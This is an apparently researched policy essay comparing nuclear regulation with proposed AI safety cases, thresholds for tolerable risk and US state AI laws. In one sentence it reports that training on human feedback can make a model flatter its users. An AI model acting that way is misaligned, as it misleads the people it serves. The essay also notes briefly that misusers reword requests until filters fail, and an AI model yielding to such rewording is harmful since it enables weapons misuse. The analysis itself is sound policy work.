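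Leading developers already publish safety frameworks, which rely on capability thresholds (limits defined by what a model can do) and list the precautions a company will take when a model crosses one. A safety case would also require the developer to explain why a model below the threshold is safe enough to release. This is extra work, but Buhl and colleagues wanted companies to begin voluntarily. They asked governments to encourage companies to do so and to consider using safety cases to check compliance with any future rules.

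In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), from a University of York group that has worked on safety cases for decades, propose broadening them to cover the whole system around a model, including the people who supervise it and the effects on privacy and fairness. One of their examples is software that recommends treatment for sepsis. The developer's claims about how it trained the software have to connect with a doctor's claims about what happens to patients, for example that the software won't recommend that a patient with high blood pressure take a drug that raises it.

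A case like that could get very long, so the York group proposes that the amount of argument and evidence should grow with how critical, new and uncertain the system is. If a new model is weaker than several that the public has used for years, its developer might need only a few pages to show that it can't do anything the older ones can't.

This is a good reply for most AI companies, but it helps frontier developers much less because their newest models are critical, novel and uncertain. Under the York group's own principle, those models need the most detailed cases.

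### One claim about weapons, from start to finish

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that a company could use to argue that its new model gives no serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. They don't say this case would be good enough for a real model.

The company first defines the scope. In the sketch, anyone with a free online account can use the model, and a second AI system watches for misuse and alerts staff. The company then states an objective. In the sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the chance of the model causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million a year or more.

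Nobody could demonstrate a failure rate as low as one in ten million a year by watching the model in use. As a statistical rule of thumb, if nothing goes wrong in *n* independent trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. Ruling out a higher rate would therefore take about 30 million years without a failure. Nuclear engineers can use component failure rates instead, but AI developers have no comparable records for the parts of a neural network.

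The sketch gets round this with an inability argument, which is that the model couldn't cause the harm even if it tried. For the weapons claim, it would go roughly like this:

1. The company has identified the ways in which a model could help a weapon-maker.
2. For each one, experts have set a red line, such as being able to help a non-expert significantly in developing a known biological threat.
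3. The model stays below every red line, with a margin for improvements that users or the company may make after release.

The evidence would include a report on how the company looked for risks, the names and conclusions of the experts, the test results with the code that produced them, and a report from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave. The margin in the sketch allows for a year of improvements in prompting and software tools. Once improvements exceed that margin, the company has to write a new case.

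The reviewer would probably press hardest on the third step. A model may fail a test because the testers prompted it badly, so failure is only partial evidence of inability. The argument also gets weaker as models improve. When a model does cross a red line, the company has to argue that its safeguards will hold, and Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to reliably assure that. A nuclear inspector who doubts a claim about fuel cladding can ask for a temperature calculation, whereas the reviewer of an AI safeguard can ask for more testing but has no accepted method for deciding when it is enough.

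In *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, the nuclear scholars Verma and Williams (2025) looked at attempts to write safety cases for AI used in high-hazard industries such as nuclear power. They found the work very limited and hard to extend, and they expected nuclear regulators' demand for certainty to be a problem.

### The critics who want more of the nuclear approach

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Feakins, Habli and Morgan argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. They object that most AI safety cases deal only with the moment of release. Engineers call an aircraft safe because of the decisions they made while designing it, and a test flight without a crash is only one piece of the evidence. The paper also describes an AI safety case that cited evidence for a claim of "no risk" of new kinds of cyberattack without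 explaining why that evidence was enough. Habli also led the York proposal.

Their version of the weapons claim starts with the training data, which contain information useful to weapon-makers. There is too much text for the company to remove all of this information, so it trains the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. That works imperfectly, so the company also has the model reason about its safety rules before answering. A named person has to accept the remaining risk or pay for more precautions. That person also has to accept side effects, since training on human feedback can make a model more likely to flatter its users. After release, the company keeps monitoring and updates the case.

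This is better engineering than a test just before release, but it would bring AI closer to the mechanism that made reactors expensive. If a reviewer objects to a filter on the model's answers, the company can probably change it in days or weeks. If the reviewer objects to the training data after training has finished, the company may have to retrain the model, which is like tearing out a reactor's concrete. A regulator could avoid this by reviewing the training plan first, as ONR does with its hold points, but then a disagreement would delay the start of training.

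Feakins and colleagues also propose using ALARP to decide when to stop reducing risk. They note that if a release carried even a tiny chance of ending humanity, the harm would seem infinite, and they suggest that the gross disproportion test solves this problem. But under that test an infinite benefit would make every affordable measure compulsory, so the test works only if somebody puts a finite value on the harm or ignores sufficiently unlikely risks.

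There is little evidence that safety cases make systems safer, which makes the extra work harder to justify. Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopt safety cases because the idea seems sound, without conclusive evidence that it works, and they warn that a case written with the wrong attitude becomes a bureaucratic exercise. This problem is familiar enough in the nuclear industry that British regulators are now trying to reset their own safety cases. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that AI companies should concentrate on gathering evidence because safety cases make people reason worse. He has a point, since someone whose job is to argue that a model is safe will tend to look for reasons that it is. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper case consists largely of evidence about risk, gathered throughout development. That would help, but only if the people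 gathering the evidence can stop a release when it shows too much risk.

### What AI law requires now

No American law yet requires a safety case for a frontier model. California passed the first state law on frontier models, SB 53, in September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework that describes how they set capability thresholds, use outside assessors and protect their models from theft.

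A "catastrophic risk" under the Act includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries by giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The definition excludes information that people can already find elsewhere in much the same form. By the time it releases a model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment, the results, and the extent of any outside involvement. It can include these in a system card, which leading companies already publish with new models.

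The company in the example would therefore have to publish a summary of its tests, but it wouldn't have to convince anyone that the tests were good enough. It would choose its own thresholds and could release its model without official permission. A reactor operator can't load fuel unless ONR is satisfied, whereas a developer that breaks the Californian law faces a penalty of at most $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). That is 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties.

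California had considered stricter rules than those in SB 53. Its governor vetoed one stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) lists safety procedures before training, annual audits and the ability to shut a model down among the duties that SB 53 left out. Legislators at one stage amended SB 53 to include annual outside audits, with a delay so that the small auditing industry could grow (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee), but the final Act doesn't contain them.

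New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers must register with the state by then, and every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours (Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026)). California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's attorney general set up a unit in November to enforce the Act (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)).

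New York's regulators can write further rules themselves, whereas California's officials recommend new definitions to the legislature. This difference matters for the nuclear warning because American nuclear guidance also grew through an agency's own decisions in the 1970s. New York may not follow the same path, but its regulators could add duties without a new vote.

Illinois added annual independent audits in July 2026. The auditors check whether a company has followed its own framework, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). The audit therefore doesn't cover precautions the company never promised, which limits what auditors can demand and gives companies a reason to promise less.

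These laws have divided people who usually favour light regulation. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, listed the RAISE Act among the worst state AI policies and warned of "mountains of paperwork". But *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, another free-market think tank, calls compulsory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. R Street's warning seems exaggerated, since companies can largely meet these duties with documents they already publish.

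There is no federal equivalent so far. The federal government has actively opposed state rules, although CSIS, in *Toward a Federal Framework*, sees a consensus forming around published safety frameworks. Two drafts in Congress would go further than the states. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan proposed one of them, the bipartisan Great American AI Act, in June 2026. It would have a federal centre license independent organisations to audit the development of large models. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, compares the act to consumer product laws.

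The Senate draft is much closer to nuclear regulation. It would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block models it considered unsafe, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care is open-ended, much like a duty to do what is reasonably practicable, and a power to block a release works like a hold point. Together they would give officials both parts of the mechanism described in the nuclear warning. Neither draft appears to have become law by early December. The EU's Code of Practice already asks developers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

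### A late model and a late reactor

In an online debate about the nuclear comparison, one contributor from the energy industry tried to imagine AI repeating the history of nuclear power. In this version, the rules keep changing, and large training runs have to stop halfway. AI becomes too expensive to compete with human workers and never takes off. When governments relax the rules, the industry can't restart because the talent has left and nobody remembers how to build a language model cheaply. The contributor wasn't sure that anyone who cites nuclear power means this literally, and thought slow vaccine development was a better example of regulation holding back progress. Another contributor thought it basically correct that over-regulation had played a huge part in making nuclear power uncompetitive.

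Applying the nuclear story to AI sounds far-fetched, but some parts are more plausible than others. The rules are quite likely to change. Whether delays would be expensive depends on how much money is tied up and for how long.

By the formula used earlier, interest at 10 per cent would add about 41 per cent to the overnight cost of a typical American reactor of 1987, which took eight years to build. Now suppose an AI company spends $1 billion on training a model over six months at the same interest rate:

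interest = ½ × $1 billion × 0.5 years × 10% = $25 million

That is 2.5 per cent of the cost. A further three months of review, with the whole sum already spent, would add another $25 million. The company can also use its computers to train or run other models while it waits, whereas a half-built reactor has no other use.

Lost sales are a more serious problem for AI than for nuclear power. The OpenAI launches whose safety reports David Robinson oversaw came about three and a half months apart. If a model leads the market for six months before a better one replaces it, a three-month review takes away half of that time, while a reactor that opens three months late loses about 0.4 per cent of a 60-year life. Delay would hurt an AI company mostly through these lost sales and very little through interest. The loss would be smaller if its rivals had to wait as long for their own reviews.

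Repeating a design, as South Korea did with its reactors, matters less for AI because companies can copy a finished model almost for free. Each reactor's concrete must be inspected, but one safety case can cover all copies of a model that are used in the same way. Even a $25 million case would cost 25 cents per user for a model with 100 million users. New versions would need new cases, although companies could reuse much of the argument.

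Few companies would be affected, as the state laws impose their full set of duties only on those with more than $500 million in revenue. Smaller firms are exempt from most of the work, but one growing towards the threshold may not welcome the added duties. A small group can also raise its own standard quickly. Under SB 53, large developers must describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and if three or four companies adopt an expensive test, the next will find it awkward to leave out. Good practice became stricter in the nuclear industry in the same way. The difference is that a Californian developer can still decline the test and publish its reasons.

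An AI company can move abroad more easily than a power station, which has to be connected to its customers' grid, but the company would still want American customers. Dunne expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as many firms did with Europe's privacy law. A foreign developer that lets people download its model is harder to regulate, since a state can do little about copies already on their computers. Because people could use that model instead, strict rules at home might deprive the public of less than the nuclear warning implies, but they would also prevent less harm.

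The loss of skills is the least convincing part of the comparison with nuclear power. Welders and site managers forget how to build reactors if nobody orders one for twenty years. AI researchers could take their knowledge to another company or country, and much of it exists as code. A worldwide pause of several years might erode AI skills too, but none of these proposals would cause such a pause.

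### What compliance costs

Nobody seems to have published a measured cost for an AI safety case or for complying with SB 53. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* says AI bills could cost billions of dollars across the economy but calls such estimates "notoriously unreliable". It instead uses three chatbots, prompted to act as compliance officers, to estimate the hours compliance would take.

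The Fortune opinion article *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) reports that a startup called PerceptIn spent more than $344,000 on compliance per deployment project, over twice its research and development costs, and later closed. This is better evidence that many overlapping rules can hurt a small company than that safety cases would burden frontier developers. PerceptIn was not a frontier developer, so its experience is not direct evidence about safety cases for frontier models.

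Figures from other fields give a rough sense of scale. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026), by two lawyers who usually disagree about how much to regulate AI, cites research that the average American firm spends 1.34 per cent of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. It also cites an official estimate of $55 billion for initial compliance with California's consumer privacy law, which covers far more companies than SB 53. For nuclear plants, it reports that quality requirements account for an estimated 23 per cent of the cost of concrete and 41 per cent of the cost of steel. AI safety cases would have no close equivalent to these costs, except perhaps in the security of data centres.

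Most of the cost of a frontier safety case would be staff time. If 50 specialists worked on one for a year at $500,000 each, it would cost $25 million. That is a large share of revenue, 5 per cent, for a company just above the $500 million threshold, but only about 0.1 per cent for a company with revenue of $20 billion. These numbers are guesses, but writing the case would have to cost at least ten times as much to become a serious obstacle for the largest developers.

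O'Keefe and Frazier expect even this cost to fall, because AI systems will be able to run safety tests, write reports and correspond with regulators. They suggest that legislators could pass a rule now that takes effect only when AI can do most of the compliance work cheaply. This would make early regulation less risky, but the danger the rule was meant to reduce might arrive before compliance becomes cheap. Automation could also make safety cases longer, since an extra appendix would cost almost nothing to write. Regulators would still have to decide whether to believe the safety case, and the company would lose sales while it waited.

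## Limits on tolerable risk in nuclear power and their absence in AI

The fourth premise of the nuclear warning is that a duty to reduce AI risk would have no stopping point. British nuclear regulators have published figures for what level of risk is too high and what level is low enough, and AI has nothing comparable. Whether this gap helps the opponents of strict AI rules depends on how nuclear regulators use the figures and whether anyone could produce similar ones for AI.

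### How Britain arrived at its figures

Britain licensed reactors for more than twenty years before its regulators published a figure for tolerable risk. A planning inquiry into the proposed Sizewell B power station in Suffolk prompted them to do so. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, reported in 1986 that the public had too little information to understand how officials regulated nuclear safety. He recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then licensed nuclear sites, publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could comment. Many experts thought the figures too uncertain and too difficult for most people to understand, and some said public discussion would only stir up objections.

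The result was HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988). By July of that year 24 organisations and individuals had sent comments, according to Hansard (1988), the record of proceedings in Parliament. The Health and Safety Commission, which oversaw HSE, agreed that the proposed levels should be tolerable for the planned reactors as long as strict regulation continued. Michael Barnes, a barrister, then examined the figures at a public inquiry into another proposed station, at Hinkley Point, and suggested tighter ones. HSE took account of his report in the revised version of 1992, which gives these figures for a person's chance of dying in any one year:

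| Yearly chance of death | What the figure marks | A comparable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Tolerability limit for workers | Work in the riskiest parts of mining |
| 1 in 10,000 | Tolerability limit for the public, near any large industrial plant | Dying in a road accident |
| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for the public near a new nuclear station | A tenth of the risk on the roads |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Broadly acceptable risk | Electrocution at home |

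HSE based the limit for workers on the risks they already took. A risk of about 1 in 1,000 was the highest that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted, and only fishermen and small groups such as divers and helicopter pilots exceeded it. Members of the public have less choice about living with an industrial risk, so HSE decided that their limit should be at least ten times stricter.

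Barnes wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000 for people near Hinkley Point. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 for industry in general but adopted his figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, noting that designers could broadly achieve it. The standard became stricter partly because the industry could meet it, which is a small example of the ratchet that critics of ALARP complain about.

A different committee could reasonably have chosen 1 in 500 or 1 in 2,000 for workers. HSE's figures have some authority because it explained where they came from and let people challenge them at a public inquiry. It also said that Parliament and the public should weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks.

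### Accidents that kill many people at once

Limits on individual risk don't distinguish scattered deaths from a disaster that kills many people at once, and that difference matters a great deal for AI. Suppose a million people each face a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of death every year. That could mean about one unrelated death a year, or a disaster about once in a million years that kills all of them. Each person's risk is broadly acceptable in both cases, but most governments would worry much more about the disaster.

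HSE wanted to weigh all the harm from a large nuclear accident, including deaths, ruined land and political disruption, against the benefits of nuclear power. It concluded that there was no agreed way to value these harms and benefits, so it compared reactors with two other dangers near London. The industrial sites at Canvey Island, on the Thames, had about a 1 in 5,000 chance each year of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties, even after safety improvements. The specification for the Thames Barrier required the chance of a freak tide overtopping it to be below 1 in 1,000 each year.

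In 1988 HSE suggested that one considerable accident every 10,000 years, from a whole programme of modern reactors, would be just tolerable. By 1992 it had given up on a limit for the whole programme, because it didn't know how risky future designs would be or how much benefit society would see in them. It preferred a limit for each plant. But fifty plants that each meet such a limit can still together pose a substantial risk, and a limit for each AI model would have the same weakness.

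In 2001 HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the approach to other industries. HSE proposed that an accident killing 50 or more people at one industrial site should count as an intolerable risk if its estimated chance was above 1 in 5,000 a year. This figure also came from Canvey Island, whose risks Parliament had discussed and ministers had judged barely tolerable.

The nuclear figures are now stricter. In the 2026 draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, the limit on the chance of accidents that would eventually kill 100 or more people is 1 in 100,000 a year. Inspectors should stop seeking improvements once that chance is below 1 in 10 million.

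Other countries have set very different limits. For an accident that would kill 1,000 people, Switzerland treats a yearly chance of 1 in a billion as unacceptable at fixed installations and in tunnels, while Britain set the limit at 1 in 10,000 for the transport of dangerous substances. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites these figures from a survey of several industries. The two limits differ by a factor of 100,000, so any agreed limit on risk is one that a single country has agreed for a single kind of activity.

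In 1986 the American regulator, the NRC, approved a policy statement under which people should bear "no significant additional risk" from nuclear plants, as the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1986) reported. The statement set two numerical goals. For people near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1 per cent of their risk from all other accidents, and the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1 per cent of their risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. Many companies had argued for 1 per cent. HSE put the average British person's risk of fatal cancer at about 1 in 300 a year, so by that figure the American cancer goal would be about 1 in 300,000 a year. The goals were not binding, but they influenced how the NRC decided whether existing plants needed new equipment.

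### What the limits have and have not stopped

HSE admitted in 2001 that its upper limits for individuals "rarely bite". Most industries do much better than the limits require, and public concern often decides whether a risk is unacceptable. ONR's figures also have no legal status. An old plant that exceeds one of them can sometimes keep running if the operator shows that it can't reasonably reduce the risk in the short term and has a clear plan to reduce it later.

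The lower figures matter more for the nuclear warning because they are the closest thing in British nuclear regulation to a written point at which inspectors leave a company alone. ONR's draft makes this conditional on a credible estimate of the risk, so the company must first convince inspectors that its calculations are sound.

Reactor costs give mixed support to the idea that published risk figures keep costs down. Much of the American cost rise happened before the NRC adopted numerical safety goals in 1986, which fits that idea. But Britain has had published limits since 1988, and the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce still called it the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. Vogtle's overruns also came long after the NRC adopted its goals. Agreeing on a risk figure for AI would probably not keep costs down by itself, especially if developers still had a legal duty to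 reduce risk below that figure as far as reasonably practicable.

### How engineers estimate very small risks

A limit of 1 in 1,000,000 is useful only if somebody can tell which side of it a plant is on. For routine radiation this is fairly easy. Workers wear devices that record their dose, and HSE put the risk of fatal cancer at 5 in 100,000 for each millisievert. A worker who receives 20 millisieverts a year therefore runs a yearly risk of:

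20 × 5/100,000 = 1/1,000

That is the tolerability limit for workers, so an employer can check whether it is within the limit by reading the devices.

Severe accidents are too rare for engineers to estimate their probability by counting them, so engineers break them down into smaller failures that happen often enough to leave records. This method is called probabilistic safety analysis in Britain and probabilistic risk assessment in America. Engineers list the events that could start an accident, such as a pump failure, and draw branching diagrams of the sequences of further failures that would let radioactivity escape. One reactor design needs many thousands of these sequences. The engineers then give each failure a probability, based where possible on the record of similar equipment.

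In a simplified example from HSE, the main pumps that supply water to a reactor's boilers fail about once in 100 years. The reactor should then shut down automatically, but the shutdown system fails about once in every 100,000 times that the plant needs it. The yearly chance of both failures is:

1/100 × 1/100,000 = 1/10,000,000

Inspectors would not normally ask for further precautions against this sequence. But they would also consider the case where the reactor shuts down properly and the emergency pumps then fail to remove the remaining heat. If that is more likely than 1 in 10 million, they will probably want a second set of pumps. If one power cut could stop both sets, they may want one set to run on electricity and the other on steam.

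Engineers can multiply the probabilities like this only if the failures are independent. They also have to fill gaps in the records with judgement, and HSE warned against taking a figure such as 1 in a million literally. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the Watts Bar and Sequoyah plants in Tennessee have the same design and owner, but the original calculations put the likelihood of an accident at Watts Bar at about 13 times that at Sequoyah. After recalculation, the difference fell to a factor of two. An error that large could move a plant from one band of risk to another.

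Companies and regulators use the estimates anyway. EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* for the reactor design at Hinkley Point C compares the plant's calculated risks with the regulator's numerical targets, as part of the argument that those risks are ALARP. The company and the regulator can then dispute specific figures, though the figures alone don't settle whether the risks are ALARP.

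The method is much weaker for software. In 1992 HSE thought nobody could justify claiming that a computer-based safety system would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, because a program can receive too many different inputs to test them all. It insisted on a simpler, hard-wired backup. Having separate teams write their own versions of a program helped only modestly, because the teams sometimes make similar mistakes.

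AI models have the same problem in a worse form. Suppose a company uses two filters to catch requests for help with a biological weapon, and each misses 1 in 100. If the filters fail independently, 1 request in 10,000 gets past both. But if the company trained them on similar examples, a request that gets past one will probably get past the other, and the real figure could be close to 1 in 100. Unlike a pump failure, misuse is also deliberate, and someone who wants a weapon will keep rewording the request until it works. HSE accepted that nobody could be certain of having covered every form of deliberate interference with a reactor, and deliberate interference is the main thing a company has to estimate for the misuse of AI.

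Nuclear regulators at first managed without estimates of the risk of plant failure. The designers of the earliest power stations could not calculate it, so they made the equipment extremely robust and added layers of protection wherever they thought something might fail. AI developers could do the same, but a regulator that relies on layers alone has no figure for judging when there are enough.

### Thresholds for AI

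A risk threshold for AI might be that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by more than a stated amount. Koessler and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, think such thresholds have several advantages. A company that set its threshold before testing a model would find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk the tests showed was acceptable. It could also compare different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and so spend its safety budget more consistently. Because a threshold doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, the company could invent better or cheaper ones.

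Koessler and colleagues mainly worry that nobody can reliably estimate the risks of AI yet. There have been few accidents to learn from, and researchers poorly understand why models fail. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about who might misuse them. A strict threshold would also reward a company for producing a low estimate. They suggest asking different experts about each step of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it, which would make the overall estimate harder to manipulate.

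It isn't clear what a threshold should measure. Cyberattacks happened before AI, so a sensible threshold would limit only the increase that a model causes. But a company could measure that increase against a world without AI or against a world that already has its competitors' models. If every company chose the second baseline, each new model might add very little risk while the total kept rising.

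Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend an indirect approach. A company would choose a tolerable level of risk, estimate which capabilities would cause a model to exceed it, and then test for those capabilities. The risk threshold would inform the decision but not determine it. They think regulators ultimately have the most legitimate claim to set such thresholds.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 166 experts surveyed in autumn 2024. The experts generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that different kinds of threshold should serve different purposes, but they did not agree on how to justify any particular threshold. They also saw conflicts of interest and the lack of reliable risk estimates as serious obstacles. The survey may overstate support for thresholds because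 it included no direct question about whether they were a suitable tool.

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to define when severe risks would become intolerable, but they could base that definition on what a model can do. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, found that some of the capability thresholds in companies' safety frameworks were still vague more than a year later. Anthropic had not yet specified which capabilities would put a model in its fourth safety level, although it expected to reach that level within two years. xAI had named its tests for dangerous capabilities but not the scores that would trigger a response.

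A clear capability threshold can also be too strict. Koessler and colleagues noted in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause a disaster and paid less attention to how likely this was. A disaster might be less likely because criminals have no access to the model, for example, or because society has improved its defences. A threshold set without considering such factors could hold back a useful model for little gain in safety.

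Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must set and justify their own criteria for accepting risk. For each serious danger, a company normally defines tiers of risk based mainly on what a model can do, and it may add estimates of probability. It must allow a safety margin and go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The code sets no common figure for acceptable risk. Officials can question a weak justification, but two companies with different attitudes to risk could still set different limits.

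California's SB 53 likewise defines only half of a risk threshold, because it gives a number of casualties but no probability. HSE's 2001 criterion for accidents gives both a number of deaths, 50, and a frequency.

A few writers have suggested numerical limits for AI. Buhl and colleagues sketch a limit of one in ten million a year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people. ONR's inspectors would stop seeking improvements at the same probability for accidents that kill 100 or more. Some extra strictness is reasonable because the AI limit covers a larger disaster, but a developer would have to stop at a probability that nuclear inspectors consider low enough to require no further improvements.

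*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a post on an online forum, collects risk limits from other fields, including one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours for American airliners and one case of core damage per 10,000 years for an American reactor. The post argues that people should accept much less risk from superintelligent AI than from a skyscraper, because a mistake could kill everyone. But it gives no numerical limit for AI. It recommends making risk as low as reasonably practicable and values caution above precise estimates, which would leave companies with the kind of open-ended duty that the nuclear warning is about.

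### The missing limit in a cost-benefit test

Suppose a safeguard would halve the yearly chance of an AI disaster that kills one million people. At £2 million a life, the deaths would count as a loss of £2 trillion. The value of the safeguard depends on how likely the disaster was to begin with:

- If the chance was 1 in 1,000,000: £2 trillion × ½ × 1/1,000,000 = £1 million a year
- If the chance was 1 in 100: £2 trillion × ½ × 1/100 = £10 billion a year

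Both probabilities are only illustrations, but no accepted method can rule out either. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes Anthropic as writing that making advanced AI safe could be anywhere from very easy to impossible.

With a disproportion factor of 10, the company would have to spend up to £10 million a year in the first case and £100 billion in the second. Lowering the factor to 2 would cut both figures by four fifths, but the difference in probability makes the second figure 10,000 times the first. For AI, the estimate of the risk therefore matters far more than the legal argument over the word "grossly". The possibility of mass deaths might also raise the factor. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, its guidance for major chemical hazards, quotes legal advice that judgements of gross disproportion should reflect large numbers of people dying at once.

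These sums support the fourth premise of the nuclear warning. A reviewer who thinks the chance is 1 in 100 can justify almost any demand, and the company can't produce operating records to show that the chance is lower. There is also no broadly acceptable level at which the reviewer would normally stop. Starting from 1 in 100, it would take 14 safeguards that each halved the risk to bring it below 1 in 1,000,000. A fifteenth would then be worth only about £600,000 a year, so the duty does have a stopping point in theory. But the company can reach it only if the reviewer accepts that the first 14 worked as well as the company says.

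The same uncertainty makes it much harder to show that an AI rule is excessive. GE Hitachi could say how little routine radiation the Welsh filters would prevent, but AI companies have no such figure for most safeguards against a catastrophe. If the safeguard in the example cost £1 billion a year, it would cost a thousand times its benefit at the lower probability and a tenth of its benefit at the higher one. People who call such a rule wasteful are relying, explicitly or not, on a low estimate of the risk.

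Without an upper limit, the duty can also be too weak. HSE observed that criteria based only on costs and benefits "do not impose an upper bound on risk". Suppose the chance of the disaster is 1 in 100, and the company installs the safeguard and reduces it to 1 in 200. A second safeguard would halve the risk again. That would be worth £5 billion a year, or £50 billion with a factor of 10, but the safeguard costs £60 billion. The company could refuse to install it and still meet its duty, even though the remaining risk would kill an average of 5,000 people a year. The chance of the disaster would be 500 times ONR's limit for a nuclear accident that kills 100 people.

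A useful limit for AI would have to cover the chance of the whole disaster, as ONR's figure for 100 or more deaths does. The British limit for individuals wouldn't be enough. If the disaster killed a million people at random from a British population of about 70 million, each person's yearly risk would be about 1 in 14,000, which is within the limit of 1 in 10,000 for the public.

Such a limit would not settle the disagreement between people who put the chance at 1 in 100 and those who put it at 1 in 1,000,000. But if they agreed that the risk was above the limit, the company could no longer keep its model in use by arguing that the next safeguard was too expensive.

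## Benefits lost to caution and losses caused by accidents

The fifth premise of the nuclear warning is that the benefits lost to strict rules outweigh the harm those rules prevent. For reactors, researchers can test part of this by counting deaths, because they know roughly what generated electricity instead of reactors. It was mostly coal and gas, which pollute the air.

### What nuclear power replaced

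Kharecha and Hansen (2013), in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power*, estimated that nuclear power prevented about 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009. They took the electricity that the world's reactors had generated and supposed that fossil fuel plants had generated it instead. In this imaginary history, coal plants replaced the reactors that ran most steadily and gas plants replaced the rest, which gave a mix of about 95 per cent coal and 5 per cent gas. The calculation is then:

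deaths prevented = electricity generated × (deaths per terawatt-hour from the fossil fuels − deaths per terawatt-hour from nuclear power)

Kharecha and Hansen used death rates of about 29 per terawatt-hour for coal, 2.8 for gas and 0.07 for nuclear power, counting both accidents and air pollution. They estimate that nuclear power prevented an average of 76,000 deaths a year from 2000 to 2009, with a range of 19,000 to 300,000 because the coal and gas rates could each be four times too high or too low.

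The number of deaths prevented depends even more on what would have replaced the reactors. If gas had replaced them all, the number would fall to about a tenth. Kharecha and Hansen thought coal more likely because coal plants were closer to reactors in size and running hours. Renewables other than hydropower supplied only 2 per cent of the world's electricity in the 2000s. Critics accused Kharecha and Hansen of treating nuclear power as the only serious alternative to fossil fuels and of picking the worst figures for coal. The two denied both charges in their *Response to comment* (2013).

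The 1.84 million deaths measure the value of reactors that companies built under strict rules, whereas the nuclear warning is about reactors that the rules delayed or prevented. The same death rates can still be used to estimate how many deaths a delay would cause. Each Hinkley Point C reactor would generate 12 terawatt-hours a year, so delaying one by a year would cause about 340 more deaths if coal plants filled the gap, or 33 if gas plants did. For a one-day delay, the figures are 0.94 and 0.09.

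The safety measure in the earlier ALARP example averted 0.054 deaths over 60 years. If installing it delayed the reactor by one day, the delay would cause more deaths than the measure averted, even if gas replaced the lost power. If the accident were ten times as likely as engineers thought, the measure would avert 0.54 deaths, which is more than a day of gas would cause but fewer than a day of coal would. If wind farms replaced the lost power, the delay would cause hardly any deaths.

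Nuclear power's low death rate is that of regulated plants, and Sofia Guerra credits licensing for the industry's safety, so looser rules might have raised the rate. But nuclear power would have to become about 38 times as deadly to match gas, and nearly 390 times as deadly to match coal. On deaths alone, this is a strong argument that the rules could have been looser in the decades when coal was the main alternative.

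### What happened when Germany and Japan closed reactors

Germany had 17 reactors when the Fukushima accident happened in Japan in March 2011. It closed eight of them almost immediately and two more by 2017. The decision was political, not a response to any change in the reactors' economics, so it is a fairly clean test of the effects of giving up nuclear power.

*The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) used hourly data to train a model to predict how much each power plant would have generated if the reactors had stayed open. The closures removed about 53 terawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced more than half of it, and imports, gas and lignite (brown coal) replaced most of the rest. The extra pollution killed more than 1,100 people a year, or about 21 for each terawatt-hour lost, which is reasonably close to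 Kharecha and Hansen's rate for coal.

The 2020 draft put the total cost at about $12 billion a year. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha's published version (2022) lowered this to between €3 billion and €8 billion, and most of the cost still came from deaths caused by air pollution.

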